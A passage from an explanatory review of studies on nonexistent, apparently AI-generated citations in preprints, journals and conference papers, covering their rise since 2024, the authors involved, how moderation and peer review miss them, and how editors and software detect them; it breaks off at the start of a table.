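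With a precision of 91%, a reader can trust most of the 4,046 cases, but without a recall figure, the reader can't tell how many others exist. Practical Neurology reports that the letter lists the missing recall figure as a limitation, along with the exclusion of references without PubMed identifiers. News reports seldom mention these limitations. The headline of Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), for example, could lead readers to mistake a minimum for a total.

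Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it gives every reference equal weight. An invented reference in an introduction may support nothing important, but in a review article the cited studies can serve as the data, so an invented one undermines the conclusion. Hosseini also considers wholly invented works the easy part of the problem and thinks inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are the larger part.

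His criticism applies to every count in the table, including Zhao's. It doesn't make any of the numbers wrong, but they are a better measure of how often authors failed to check a reference than of damage to scientific conclusions. CIDRAP reports that review articles in the audit had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers, which is a worrying sign of possible damage.

### When the rise began and how steep it was

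Nearly all the counts that cover more than one period show an increase, and the two PubMed Central studies, by Topaz and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, both found the sharpest growth in mid-2024. This agreement is better evidence of the timing than either study alone, because their methods have different weaknesses. A growing number of real works missing from the catalogues could inflate Zhao's trend, but it should matter less in Topaz's audit, which covered only references with a PubMed identifier. The audit probably missed most fakes, but its trend is still sound if the share it missed stayed about the same.

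The jump in nonexistent citations came later in conference proceedings than on arXiv. *HalluCitation Matters* reports 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025, and over half of the 2025 cases were at EMNLP, the last of that year's three conferences. Because authors submit conference papers months before the event, many papers in the 2024 proceedings predate the steep rise on arXiv.

The size of the reported increase depends on the baseline. Topaz and colleagues report a 12-fold rise between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the share of affected papers in *HalluCitation Matters* grew ninefold in a year. Xu and colleagues found a much smaller rise, from an average of 0.89% of papers in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Their baseline includes two years after ChatGPT's release, as well as untraceable references that probably had nothing to do with language models. Zhao and colleagues subtract the earlier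 level of untraceable references, so their rates start from zero and the increase can't be meaningfully expressed as a multiple.

Few of the teams have data on how common nonexistent citations were before ChatGPT. The audit's data begin in January 2023 and those of *HalluCitation Matters* in 2024. Bienz and colleagues have data for 2021 but none between then and 2025, so their results are consistent with a rise at any time in those four years.

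İlter is the exception, with a "phantom rate" of 17% in AI survey papers that hardly changed from September 2024 to January 2026. As most of those phantoms were probably real references with damaged text, the flat trend says little about invented ones. İlter's rates for single papers ranged from 0% to 59%, and with only 50 papers, an increase of half a percentage point would have been invisible. Only 48 of the 5,514 references, or 0.9%, resembled no record at all. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

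### Counts from 2026

Zhao's data stop in August 2025, so only later counts can show what happened next. The audit found one affected paper in 277 for early 2026, compared with one in 458 for 2025, but the 2025 figure is an average for the whole year and understates the rate at the end of it, because the rate rose during the year. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers is a better comparison because CIDRAP gives it for the end of 2025. It rose 11%, from 51.3 at the end of 2025 to 56.9 in early 2026.

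The 2026 data cover only seven weeks. At the audit's average pace, that period would include about 380 affected papers, so chance could move the rate by about 10% in either direction. The figures fit either continued growth or a plateau.

Denny and colleagues found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, the main American conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Those 17 were in seven publications, so a few careless authors could account for much of the rise. Badalova and Mayr say the organisers of ACL 2026 reported that checks of the final versions found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 accepted papers. *HalluCitation Matters* lists 86 affected papers for ACL 2025, including workshops. The two ACL counts do not establish a trend, because they come from different searches and the 2025 search covered only references to ACL venues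 and arXiv.

The figures for ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, are the easiest to misuse because they cover flagged citations, not confirmed fakes. GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in the submissions and flagged 9,000 for checking by hand. The programme chairs told *Nature* that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, but declined to say how many they had rejected for hallucinated references. *HALLMARK* notes that the conference reported a significant rate of false positives.

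## Who cites the fakes and who is credited

Zhao and colleagues examined whether the invented references came from a few papers full of them or from many papers with one or two each. They grouped papers by the share of their references that went unmatched and measured how much each group's share of all papers grew over the study period. The table gives this growth in percentage points.

| Repository | Papers with up to 10% unmatched | Papers with 50% or more unmatched |
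|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +3.6 | +0.10 |
| bioRxiv | +1.5 | +0.17 |
| SSRN | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| PubMed Central | +1.4 | +0.02 |

The arXiv papers in the study list 30 references on average, so an unmatched share of up to 10% usually means one to three references. Papers with that share increased about 35 times as much on arXiv as papers whose references were mostly unmatched. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a "few bad apples" cannot explain the rise.

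That conclusion fits SSRN less well. The share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the repository, and the 23-point rise was almost certainly at SSRN. The two groups in the table account for only about 9 of those 23 points, so most of SSRN's growth must have come from papers with 10% to 50% of their references unmatched.

Counting papers also doesn't show how many fakes the worst ones contain. At the August 2025 rate, 100 SSRN papers of average length would contain about 120 invented references. If most of the references in two of those papers were invented, those two would contain at least 20 of the 120 if each listed 20 references, and at least 64 if their lists were of average length.

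The fakes in PubMed Central may be more concentrated too. The August rate implies about 14 invented references per 100 papers. If PubMed Central had the smallest rise in affected papers, about 2 percentage points, those 14 would be in roughly two papers, or seven in each. This would help explain *Nature*'s low count of affected publications. Seven per paper is probably too high, though, because the August rate was near the peak and the rise in affected papers may be an average over a longer period.

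None of these figures show how many people are responsible, since one author can post ten papers with a single fake in each.

### Fields

The social sciences and computer science have the highest rates of nonexistent citations. The social science papers came from SSRN, those in computer science, mathematics and physics from arXiv, and those in medicine, biology and environmental science from PubMed Central. Comparing social science with medicine therefore also means comparing a preprint site with a collection of journal articles. Comparisons within arXiv are safer, and computer science has a much higher rate there than mathematics or physics.

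Computer scientists also seem to use language models for writing more than researchers in other fields do. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that by September 2024 language models had substantially altered 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts on arXiv, compared with 7.7% in mathematics.

### The link with AI-assisted writing

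To test this link across all of arXiv, Zhao and colleagues used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to score a random sample of 127,182 abstracts, about 10% of the total. Pangram gives each stretch of an abstract a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged these scores, weighted by length. They then averaged the abstracts' scores for each subfield and subtracted that subfield's pre-ChatGPT average, because human writing resembles AI writing more in some subfields than in others.

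Subfields with more AI-assisted writing tended to have higher rates of hallucinated citations. The correlation was 0.441, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in AI-assisted writing statistically account for about 19% of the variation in rates between subfields (the square of 0.441).

The researchers repeated the test on all the arXiv abstracts with Liang's method. It compares word frequencies in human abstracts and in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, then finds the mixture of the two that best fits a text. The correlation was 0.363, which accounts for about 13% of the variation. Liang and colleagues designed the method for large groups of papers, and a score for a single abstract is much less reliable. Averaging scores over a subfield removes some of the noise. The remaining noise would usually weaken a correlation, so the true relationship may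 be stronger than either figure.

Because a correlation across subfields can't show whether the AI-assisted papers are the ones with the fakes, Zhao and colleagues also compared individual papers. Those with higher AI scores had higher rates of fake citations under both methods. But the scores describe only abstracts, and an author who has a chatbot polish an abstract may never ask it for sources. Authors in a hurry might use AI more and also check their references less. Authors writing in a second language might use AI more and also cite more regional journals under translated titles, which the search tends to miss. The correlations make it hard to argue that language models have nothing to do with the rise, but they don't show how much of it the models caused.

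### Authors with few earlier papers

For each paper with an unmatched reference, Zhao and colleagues randomly picked a control paper whose references had all matched, from the same month and research area. They compared how many papers the last authors had published before 2023, since in many fields the last author is the senior one. They weighted each unmatched reference by *p*, the estimated chance that it was invented.

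Researchers whose papers had hallucinated references had published much less than the controls. They were also more likely, particularly on SSRN, to have published nothing before 2023. By 2025 they had nearly caught up in annual output. The last column of the table is not in the paper but follows from the other two.

| Repository | Papers before 2023, relative to controls | Growth by 2025, relative to controls | Implied difference in 2025 |
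|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 62% fewer | 1.93 times | 27% fewer |
| bioRxiv | 63% fewer | 2.22 times | 17% fewer |
| SSRN | 73% fewer | 3.13 times | 16% fewer |
| PubMed Central | 27% fewer | 1.33 times | 3% fewer |

Mathematics and economics papers often list authors alphabetically, so the last author may not be senior. The researchers also repeated the comparison using the most published author on each paper, and using citations instead of publications. The early gap still appeared and still narrowed by 2025, though usually by less.

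Zhao and colleagues interpret the narrowing as a marked increase in output, consistent with language models helping inexperienced researchers write more. But the pre-2023 figure is a career total, while the 2025 figure covers one year. Suppose two authors each publish two papers every year, one since 2013 and the other since 2021. By the end of 2022, the veteran has 20 papers and the newcomer has 4, a gap of 80%. In 2025 both publish two, so the gap disappears even though neither has become more productive. The comparison is good evidence that the authors are less experienced, but weak evidence that their output has risen sharply.

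Selection could also distort the comparison. Prolific authors have more papers that could serve as controls, so a random draw picks them more often and makes the controls look too experienced. They also have more chances to cite a fake, which works in the opposite direction. The researchers therefore added a control group matched on how many papers the last author published in the year of the citing paper. The gap in earlier publications remained in all four repositories, so this kind of selection is unlikely to explain it. The researchers can't use this group to test whether the gap closed, because for papers from 2025 the matching makes the two groups' publication counts for that year equal.

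A similar problem led to a dispute over the group's earlier work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that researchers' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN after they adopted language models. It dated adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged one of a researcher's abstracts. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) objected that a detector is more likely to flag someone in a month when they post more papers. If it flags 10% of papers at random, a researcher with one paper that month has a 10% chance of a flag, and a researcher with five has a 41% chance. The months before the first flag are then unusually quiet, so output seems to rise afterwards. When Renault and colleagues flagged arXiv papers at random, they found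 an apparent rise almost as large as the one they found with a real detector.

The original group accepted that this bias exists but argued that it is too small to explain the result. In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), they assigned flags at random, at the same rate as the detector, and still found output about 13% or 20% higher with the detector, depending on how strict it was. They make no causal claim. An association between AI use and output therefore seems likely, though it is probably smaller than first estimated. It doesn't show that authors who cite fakes became more productive.

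Solo authors and small teams have higher rates of hallucinated citations than large teams. This may be because a larger team has more people who might notice a reference they don't recognise. Research field could also explain part of the difference, because the researchers adjusted these rates for each repository's average but describe no adjustment for field. On arXiv, for instance, the large teams include big physics collaborations, and physics has a lower rate than computer science.

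### Who gets the credit

To find out whose names appear on invented works, Zhao and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar for every paper under each author name listed in unmatched arXiv references. Because many people share a name, they kept only papers close in subject to the citing paper, as measured by a program that turns titles and abstracts into numerical coordinates. They counted an author as real if at least one paper remained. For comparison, they used matched references from papers in the same subfield and month with equally long reference lists.

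Authors named in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to correspond to real people. Those who did had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in the comparison group. The results were similar with a stricter or looser subject filter.

These figures may overstate how famous the credited people are. A name like Wei Zhang belongs to many researchers, several of whom may work on machine learning, and the filter would treat them as one very productive author. If models tend to invent authors with common names, some of the apparent prominence comes from merged records. The comparison group has the same problem, but the errors cancel out only if common names are as frequent in real references as in fake ones. Checking a few hundred of the credited authors by hand would settle this. People who share a name can also share a speciality, so changing how close the subjects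 must be is not enough.

The share of male names was also 6.4 percentage points higher in hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues report this as a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies that about 84% of names in the comparison group and about 91% of those in hallucinated references counted as male. They inferred gender with a program that uses name records covering more than 150 countries to estimate the probability that a name belongs to a woman. They counted any name with a probability below 0.5 as male, whether it was 0.49 or 0.01. Many Chinese names give little indication of gender when written in the Latin alphabet, and a name can't establish how a person identifies.

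The researchers call the gender result "suggestive". Part of it may come from the skew towards productive authors, since men are overrepresented among senior researchers and the regression does not adjust for productivity. However, a separate test suggests that models recognise some groups of scientists better than others. In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues asked models about 100,000 physicists and found that recognition rose with citations and was uneven across gender and geography.

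### The real references that models suggest

Several experiments indicate that the skew toward prominent authors in fake references also appears when models suggest real works. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and had GPT-4 suggest replacements without searching the web. About 64% of its suggestions existed. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for publication year, journal or conference, title length and number of authors.

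Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, then tested GPT-4o on 10,000 papers from many fields. Around 90% of the real works it suggested were among the top 10% most cited for their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%. Models recall famous papers more accurately, so the real suggestions could be famous simply because GPT-4o garbled the obscure ones. To test this, Algaba and colleagues compared the real suggestions with an equal number of the most cited works in each paper's actual reference list, and found that the model's suggestions still had more citations.

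GPT-4o also favored works by small teams, a tendency found in the hallucinated references in Zhao's data too, and it suggested fewer of the citing authors' own papers. *Citing Less Critically* reports a similar pattern for six models, with 0.5% to 1.6% of their citations going to the citing authors or their direct collaborators, compared with 7% to 10% of the citations people chose. Models may therefore reduce bias towards colleagues while increasing bias towards fame.

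It would be hard to spot these choices from how the works in a reference list cite one another. In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) trained a program to distinguish GPT-4o's lists from human ones using these links, and it was right only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Programs that also used the wording of the titles reached 93%.

These experiments mostly tested what models recall without a search tool, so using one might reduce the bias. But models can also be biased when they choose among retrieved papers. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120 on one machine-learning topic and let them cite up to ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the author names were false, the years were shuffled, and the citation counts were hidden.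 Each model gave 23% to 30% of its citations to the twelve papers it cited most, compared with about 16% for random choice. Models from different companies favored much the same papers. Eight experts who did part of the same task showed no clear shared preference, although one of them did most of the work. The models may have recognised some titles from training, so fame could still have affected their choices.

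Zhao and colleagues looked for the same skew in published work. They reasoned that a paper with hallucinated references probably also contains real ones that a model suggested. The real references in such papers tended to credit more productive and more cited authors than the references in control papers did. But Zhao and colleagues matched the papers on date, subfield and length of the reference list, not on the citing author's experience. Newcomers may cite famous researchers because they have heard of them, whether or not they use a chatbot.

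The group's own earlier study found no such skew. Kusumegi and colleagues reported that after authors adopted language models, they cited more books, and the works they cited were about 2% less cited and about four months younger than would otherwise be expected. According to *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, the team counted only citations it could confirm as real, so fakes did not affect the result. Both findings can be true. The earlier data end in June 2024, about when hallucinated citations began their steepest rise, and they cover everyone whose abstracts looked AI-assisted, including people who used a model only to improve their English. The later comparison covers papers whose authors probably took references from a model. It is still unknown how far models have shifted citations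 in the literature as a whole.

If the skew is real, it would affect the distribution of credit more than the fakes do. In the earlier example of 1,000 references, 50 of them from a chatbot, three fakes reached print, along with 40 real references that the chatbot had chosen. A citation to a nonexistent paper often adds nothing to the named author's record, because there is no paper to credit. Each of the 40 real references raises a paper's citation count, which makes that paper look more important to later readers and models. Better reference checking would remove the three fakes but not the 40 real references.

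## What moderation, peer review and databases let through

After an author submits a manuscript, a moderator, editor, reviewer or copy-editor could still notice an invented reference. If none of them does, the reference enters the published record, and search engines then index it.

### Moderation at arXiv

arXiv's moderators have long relied on what Ginsparg calls "the one look approximation to peer review". Singh (2025), who interviewed him for the research institute Data & Society, describes moderators skimming ten to fifteen abstracts a day for signs that an author doesn't know the field. A typical case is a paper announcing that Einstein was wrong without addressing the work that has already dealt with such claims. Language models make these signs harder to see. They write fluently and supply plenty of citations, so a list of invented articles by well-known researchers might even help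 a weak paper through.

arXiv's workload has also grown. It received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025, and the share it rejects has risen sharply since 2023. Ginsparg told Singh that the surge comes mainly from new submitters.

Zhao and colleagues ran their search on 30,981 submissions that arXiv rejected between January 2022 and August 2025, and these contained about 1.06 million references. By August 2025 the estimated rate of hallucinated citations in rejected papers was 2.2%, or 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But accepted papers contain far more references in total, so the researchers estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations passed moderation.

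If both figures describe the same period, rejected papers had about 6 references for every 100 in accepted papers. Moderation stopped 21% of the fakes, whereas rejecting the same number of references at random would have stopped about 6%. That is a fair result for a process in which nobody routinely reads the reference list. Moderators probably turned away most of the rejected papers for faults other than fake references.

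The published rates are slightly inconsistent. If 2.2% is 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers, that rate is about 0.49%, but the paper elsewhere gives 0.39% for arXiv in August 2025. The difference is too large to be rounding, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain it. They may have left out the adjustment for cited venues when they compared the two groups. Using 0.39% would raise the ratio to 5.6 and lower the share of fakes that passed from 78.8% to about 75%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

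A bigger concern is that the researchers processed the two groups differently. They extracted references from accepted papers with GROBID, but converted rejected papers to plain text and used AnyStyle. In Zhao and colleagues' test on 2,201 arXiv papers, the two GROBID methods shared 94% of their references, while the plain-text method shared only 85% to 86% with either. If the plain-text method also damages more titles, more of the real works cited in rejected papers will go unmatched. Measuring the rise from 2022 within the rejected papers would remove any constant error, but not the effect of a change in who is rejected. The newcomers Ginsparg describes may cite more obscure works than the people arXiv turned away in 2022. The rate in rejected papers is probably well above the rate in accepted ones, but 4.5 is a rough figure.

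The data also predate arXiv's stricter rules for computer science, introduced in October 2025, and its one-year bans for inappropriate AI-generated content, which Ars Technica (2026) reported in May 2026.

### From preprint to journal article

To see whether journals remove the fakes that repositories let through, Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints into print.

| Stage | Preprints |
|---|---|
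| In the study | 261,928 |
| With at least one unmatched reference | 9,245 |
| Published elsewhere by December 2025 | 3,992 |
| Available in PubMed Central under a suitable licence | 2,241 |

The researchers compared the reference list of each of the 2,241 preprints with that of the published article and noted which unmatched titles were still there. Some of those titles belonged to real works, so the researchers used the probability *p* to estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published articles.

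The 85% figure covers only preprints that were later published, so it leaves out any manuscript that journals rejected because of its references. Peer review may therefore catch more than 15% of fake citations. Suppose journals receive 100 manuscripts with one fake citation each. They reject 60 and publish 40, and 34 of the published papers still contain the fake. The survival rate among published papers is 85%, but only 34% of the fakes reached print.

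Of the 9,245 preprints, 5,253 had not appeared elsewhere by December 2025. Journals may have rejected some, while others were still under review or had never been submitted. Preprints from the summer of 2025, when fakes were most common, had only a few months to get through review. The 85.3% is therefore based disproportionately on older preprints, in which a smaller share of the unmatched references was invented. The researchers give no margin of error for this figure.

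The figure measures how often a fake reference disappears from a paper that a journal goes on to publish, which is about one time in seven. A fake can disappear without anyone noticing that it was fake, because authors cut and replace references when they revise. The supplement gives no survival rate for real references, but if authors drop 10% of those as well, journals removed hardly any fakes on purpose.

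Grounded AI's figures suggest journals stop far more. Its chief executive, Joe Shockman, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in publications, and *Nature* took this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of them. Grounded AI sells this screening to publishers, so it benefits if they believe their submissions contain many fakes. The comparison is also based on flags rather than confirmed fakes. The submissions came from pilot programmes with publishers and may not be typical. If authors send a rejected manuscript to several journals, the software can flag the same fake each time.

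Both findings could still be right, because a journal can keep out fake references by rejecting the manuscripts that contain them. For example, a journal might receive 1,000 manuscripts with 40 references each, and 1% of the references, or 400, might be fake. If it publishes 250 of the manuscripts and the rate in those is ten times lower, at 0.1%, 10 fakes reach print. If 85% of the fakes in accepted manuscripts survive, those 250 contained about 12 when submitted. The journal would then have removed about two fakes by correcting manuscripts and about 388 by rejecting others.

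Alison Johnston, an editor at the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Unless the author fixes the references or gives up on the paper, a rejected submission may still be published with them in a less careful journal.

### What reviewers check

Reviewers rarely look for nonexistent works. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, read the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six leading computing conferences. Only ICLR told reviewers to look up citations, and it didn't specify how many.

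They also interviewed 12 reviewers, most of whom treated citation checking as optional. One said that a paper might have a hundred citations, of which three to five matter. Reviewers looked more closely at works used to define a research gap or as a point of comparison, and tended to skip background citations if the argument seemed reasonable. They are therefore unlikely to notice an invented article among the background citations. Another interviewee said that someone who doesn't know the field well can't verify 90% of citations.

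That remark concerns whether a source supports a claim, which takes reading and expertise to judge. Checking that the source exists usually takes only a quick search, but reviewers need a reason to do one. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Both samples are small and come mostly from computing, but Topaz also told 林 that journals' review procedures were never designed to catch fabricated references.

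The check can fail even when almost the whole reference list is invented. The Springer Nature article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, on mental health care after bowel surgery, had 12 nonexistent references out of 14 (Retraction Watch, 2026). A librarian found them after publication by searching for every entry. The author said she had submitted the wrong list, but the first replacement she sent to Retraction Watch contained more nonexistent works.

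### Journal rank

A journal's standing offers limited protection against hallucinated citations. Zhao and colleagues divided the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by "hit rate", the share of a journal's papers that are among the 10% most cited for their field and year. The rate of hallucinated citations was markedly higher in the group with the lowest hit rates and markedly lower in the group with the highest. Across the other eight groups, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

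The ranking doesn't show whether the most highly cited journals have a low rate of fake citations because they check better or because of who publishes there. Authors with long publication records cite fewer fakes, and they probably publish more often in highly cited journals.

Other evidence also suggests that a prestigious venue doesn't guarantee real references. Naddaf and Quill found no clear difference among the five large publishers in their sample, each of which had more than five publications with references the pair couldn't verify. Russinovich and colleagues found likely hallucinated references even in award-winning conference papers, which reviewers and prize committees had presumably read more carefully than most.

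Peer-reviewed articles don't always have a lower rate of nonexistent citations than preprints. In August 2025, PubMed Central's estimated rate was 0.27%, lower than arXiv's and SSRN's but higher than the 0.21% for bioRxiv, the preprint site closest to it in subject. Comparing PubMed Central with bioRxiv is a poor test of peer review, though, because PubMed Central includes much more medicine and most of its August articles were written months before bioRxiv's August preprints.

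### How a fake gets into Google Scholar

When Google Scholar indexes a paper and can't link one of its references to a known work, it may create an entry from that reference and mark it "[CITATION]". Tay explains that such an entry usually has no abstract or link to the text, but has a citation count. He suspects that Google Scholar creates these entries only when more than one paper contains the same reference.

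These entries let people find books and reports that exist only in print. Tay's blog posts have such entries because scholars have cited them. But an entry for an invented article looks much the same, and library software may turn it into a catalogue record with a button for requesting a copy.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the share of references to works that had no record of their own in the open catalogues or Google Scholar, but for which Google Scholar had a citation entry or another paper containing the exact title. One such mention was enough for a reference to be included in this measure, whereas their main count treats a work as real after three. The share rose steeply from 2024 in all four repositories.

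Many of the works in that share are real but obscure, so it is not a count of fakes in Google Scholar. The scale of the PubMed Central graph runs from 0.6% to 1.1% and the data start in 2022, so the share there was already about 0.6% or more before ChatGPT. Only the later rise is evidence of language models' influence. A single paper can make its own invented reference searchable, so the share also doesn't show that authors are copying fakes from one another.

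Authors were copying nonexistent references before chatbots existed. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) reports that the Dutch statistician Pieter Kroonenberg looked for an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" and found that neither it nor its journal existed. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing traces it to the publisher Elsevier, which had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. Nearly 400 articles in Web of Science, a major citation database, cited it. Some authors may have forgotten to delete the sample from their reference lists.

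A faulty database record can spread just as easily. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real machine-learning paper, AugMix, in 16 conference papers. The error probably came from OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, whose "cite" button returned the wrong title. In their survey, 72.6% of respondents used Google Scholar's equivalent button to prepare references. An author who finds an invented article on Google Scholar can import a formatted reference to it with one click.

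### Checks that a fake can pass

Once papers have cited a nonexistent work, searching for its title no longer reliably shows that it is fake. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the nonexistent work with 43 citations. It replied that the work existed and offered the web page of an article citing it as evidence. A paid version sometimes identified the work as fake because it found a social media post exposing the fake, but the answer varied with the prompt.

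Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are safer because they lack entries of this kind, but they can still link an invented reference to a real article with a similar title. The real article then gets an undeserved citation, and the invented reference looks like a genuine one with a typing error.

People can also upload invented work directly. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), the preprint on recurring names such as Elena Vasquez, reports 1,655 records on Zenodo, the public archive, that were attributed to two journals that don't exist. Vasquez was the most frequent author. The records gave publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the DOI registry shows that the uploader registered 99% of them in March and April 2026.

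Each record has a working DOI, so a reference to one would pass a check that only tests whether the DOI works. The false dates could also convince a reader that the paper is too old to have been written by a chatbot. Brzozowski and Chung show that other databases could import these records, but not that any have. They did find two papers credited to another invented author, Elara Voss, in Semantic Scholar, one of the two catalogues that Zhao's group used. A reference to such a paper doesn't meet Zhao's definition of nonexistent, because the paper exists.

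These changes will make the study harder to repeat. As more fake citations reach three mentions, the same search will count more of them as real, and the estimate will fall further below the true number.

### Whether future models will learn the fakes

Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations", because developers train models on the same open papers. They did not test this, but they cite a 2024 *Nature* article by Shumailov and colleagues, who showed that models deteriorate when each generation is trained on the previous one's output. In those experiments, most or all of the training text came from a model, while an estimated 4 in 1,000 references on arXiv are hallucinated. Xu and colleagues mention the same loop only as a possibility.

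Tay doubts that fakes in the training data matter much, because each one appears so rarely. Models most accurately reproduce the details of works that many papers cite, so a model is unlikely to memorise an invented article that appears in one or two reference lists. It is more likely to memorise a fake with hundreds of citations.

There is some evidence that one model's inventions can pass to another. Brzozowski and Chung describe earlier work on models given extra training on text generated by Claude, Anthropic's model. Those models produced the name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", Claude's usual choice for a fictional expert at the time, across five unrelated subjects. But the name appeared repeatedly in that concentrated training, which is a much stronger signal than a single false reference among billions of words.

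But the same preprint shows that an invention can become common online without becoming more common in later models. Asked 30 times for a fictional expert, Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025 used the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers. The later Sonnet 4.6 used it in 6% and Opus 4.7 in 10%, even though the name had spread across the web in the meantime. Brzozowski and Chung infer from the outputs alone that Anthropic deliberately suppressed the name.

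Tay knows of no direct test of the loop for references, but suggests checking whether models produce well-known old fakes more often than expected. Elsevier's sample article would be a good candidate, since hundreds of papers cited it before chatbots existed. The loop can also occur through search, without any training. ChatGPT identified a fake reference as real because it had found a paper citing that reference.

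## How editors and repositories find and handle fake references

Chatbots are unreliable at recognising fake references, so people still have to check doubtful ones. Each check takes a few minutes, but checking all 40 references in a typical list could take most of a working day. Journals and conferences that screen for fakes therefore use software to flag suspicious references and have people check only those.

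### Checking a reference by hand

*Nature*'s news team checked references in a fixed order for the feature by Naddaf and Quill. They tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked in the cited journal's own archive, and stopped once they found the work. An editor can also ask the author for a copy. For the invented article on single-session interventions, which the reference places in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351 to 378, the steps would go like this:

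1. Follow the DOI. It leads nowhere, which is a warning sign but not proof, because people mistype DOIs and language models sometimes attach invented ones to real papers. If a DOI does work, the editor still has to compare titles, since it may belong to another article.
2. Search for the exact title in quotation marks. Only a page for the work itself counts, such as the publisher's page or the full text. A search for this title may now find the *Nature* feature, which prints it as an example of a fake.
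3. Open volume 18 in the journal's archive, look for the title in the contents and see which article occupies pages 351 to 378.
4. Ask the author for a copy. Anyone who has read the article should have one, or be able to say where they found it.

The journal's archive gives the best evidence because it should list every article the journal has published. If the title is missing, the reference is wrong as written. It could still be a garbled reference to something real, so the editor should also look for similar titles among the named authors' publications. Without a complete archive, it is very hard to prove that an article does not exist. The 13 publications that *Nature*'s team could not classify included some that cited regional journals in languages other than English, and others with mistakes a person could easily have made.

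An author's reply can settle the matter. A reply about the PNAS commentary, for instance, could presumably have supplied the correct references from the original list. But the editor has to check the reply too, as the faulty replacement list for the bowel surgery article shows. Asking the person credited with the cited work can be quicker. In 2025, for example, a paper in a Springer Nature journal cited a nonexistent work attributed to Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, who would have known at once that he had not written it.

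A check can flag a real work as fake. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) found that its software had flagged a real paper because the citation gave the title in English translation. In Tay's test of two academic search tools, the checker flagged seven real works, most often because a study had different titles in different versions. Other causes were missing DOIs, a wrong first author (often because of how a database formats names) and damaged titles, such as "Cite Unseen" shortened to "Unseen".

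Google Scholar links for two of the ten references in the *Lancet* letter on fabricated references returned no results, according to a reader's comment on Retraction Watch's article. The reader did not suggest that those works were fake.

### Searching for suspicious references

Alison Johnston, the political science editor who rejected a quarter of her January submissions, uses iThenticate, a program that journals normally use to detect plagiarism. It compares a manuscript, including its reference list, with published text. A real reference has often appeared in other papers in almost the same words, so it should match in full. An invented one may match only in part, for instance if it combines a real journal with a made-up title. Johnston checks the unusual and partial matches by hand. A correct reference to a rarely cited work could also match poorly, so a poor match doesn't prove that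 a reference is fake.

Others search papers that are already published. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist, uses Python programs to look for DOIs that fail or do not fit the rest of the reference. He has checked and reported more than 500 papers on PubPeer, a site for discussing published research. Another commenter on the Retraction Watch article, or possibly the same one, searched for references that listed both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors and found more than 300 suspicious articles. These searches take little effort, but each finds only fakes with a particular flaw.

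### How screening software works

According to Tay, most reference checkers compare each entry in an uploaded reference list with open databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Scholar Sidekick, the checker in Tay's test, uses an identifier such as a DOI to retrieve the official record, then checks the reference's title, first author, year and journal against it. Without an identifier, it has to rely on the title, and its results are much less certain.

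Veracity, Grounded AI's program, also searches the web. It looks for an exact match or the closest one, then separates major faults, such as a different title or a missing author, from minor ones. It treats a missing article as especially suspicious if the databases cover the journal, because the article should be easy to find. GPTZero's tool also combines database and web searches.

Naddaf and Quill also mention two free tools. Authors can use the open-source CheckIfExist before submission to check one or more references against scholarly databases. Cabanac helped the French national research agency CNRS develop bibCheck for its scientists. The tool checks whether a cited work exists and whether a journal has retracted it. Naddaf and Quill report no error rates for either tool.

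The available results for other tools measure different things:

| Tool | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
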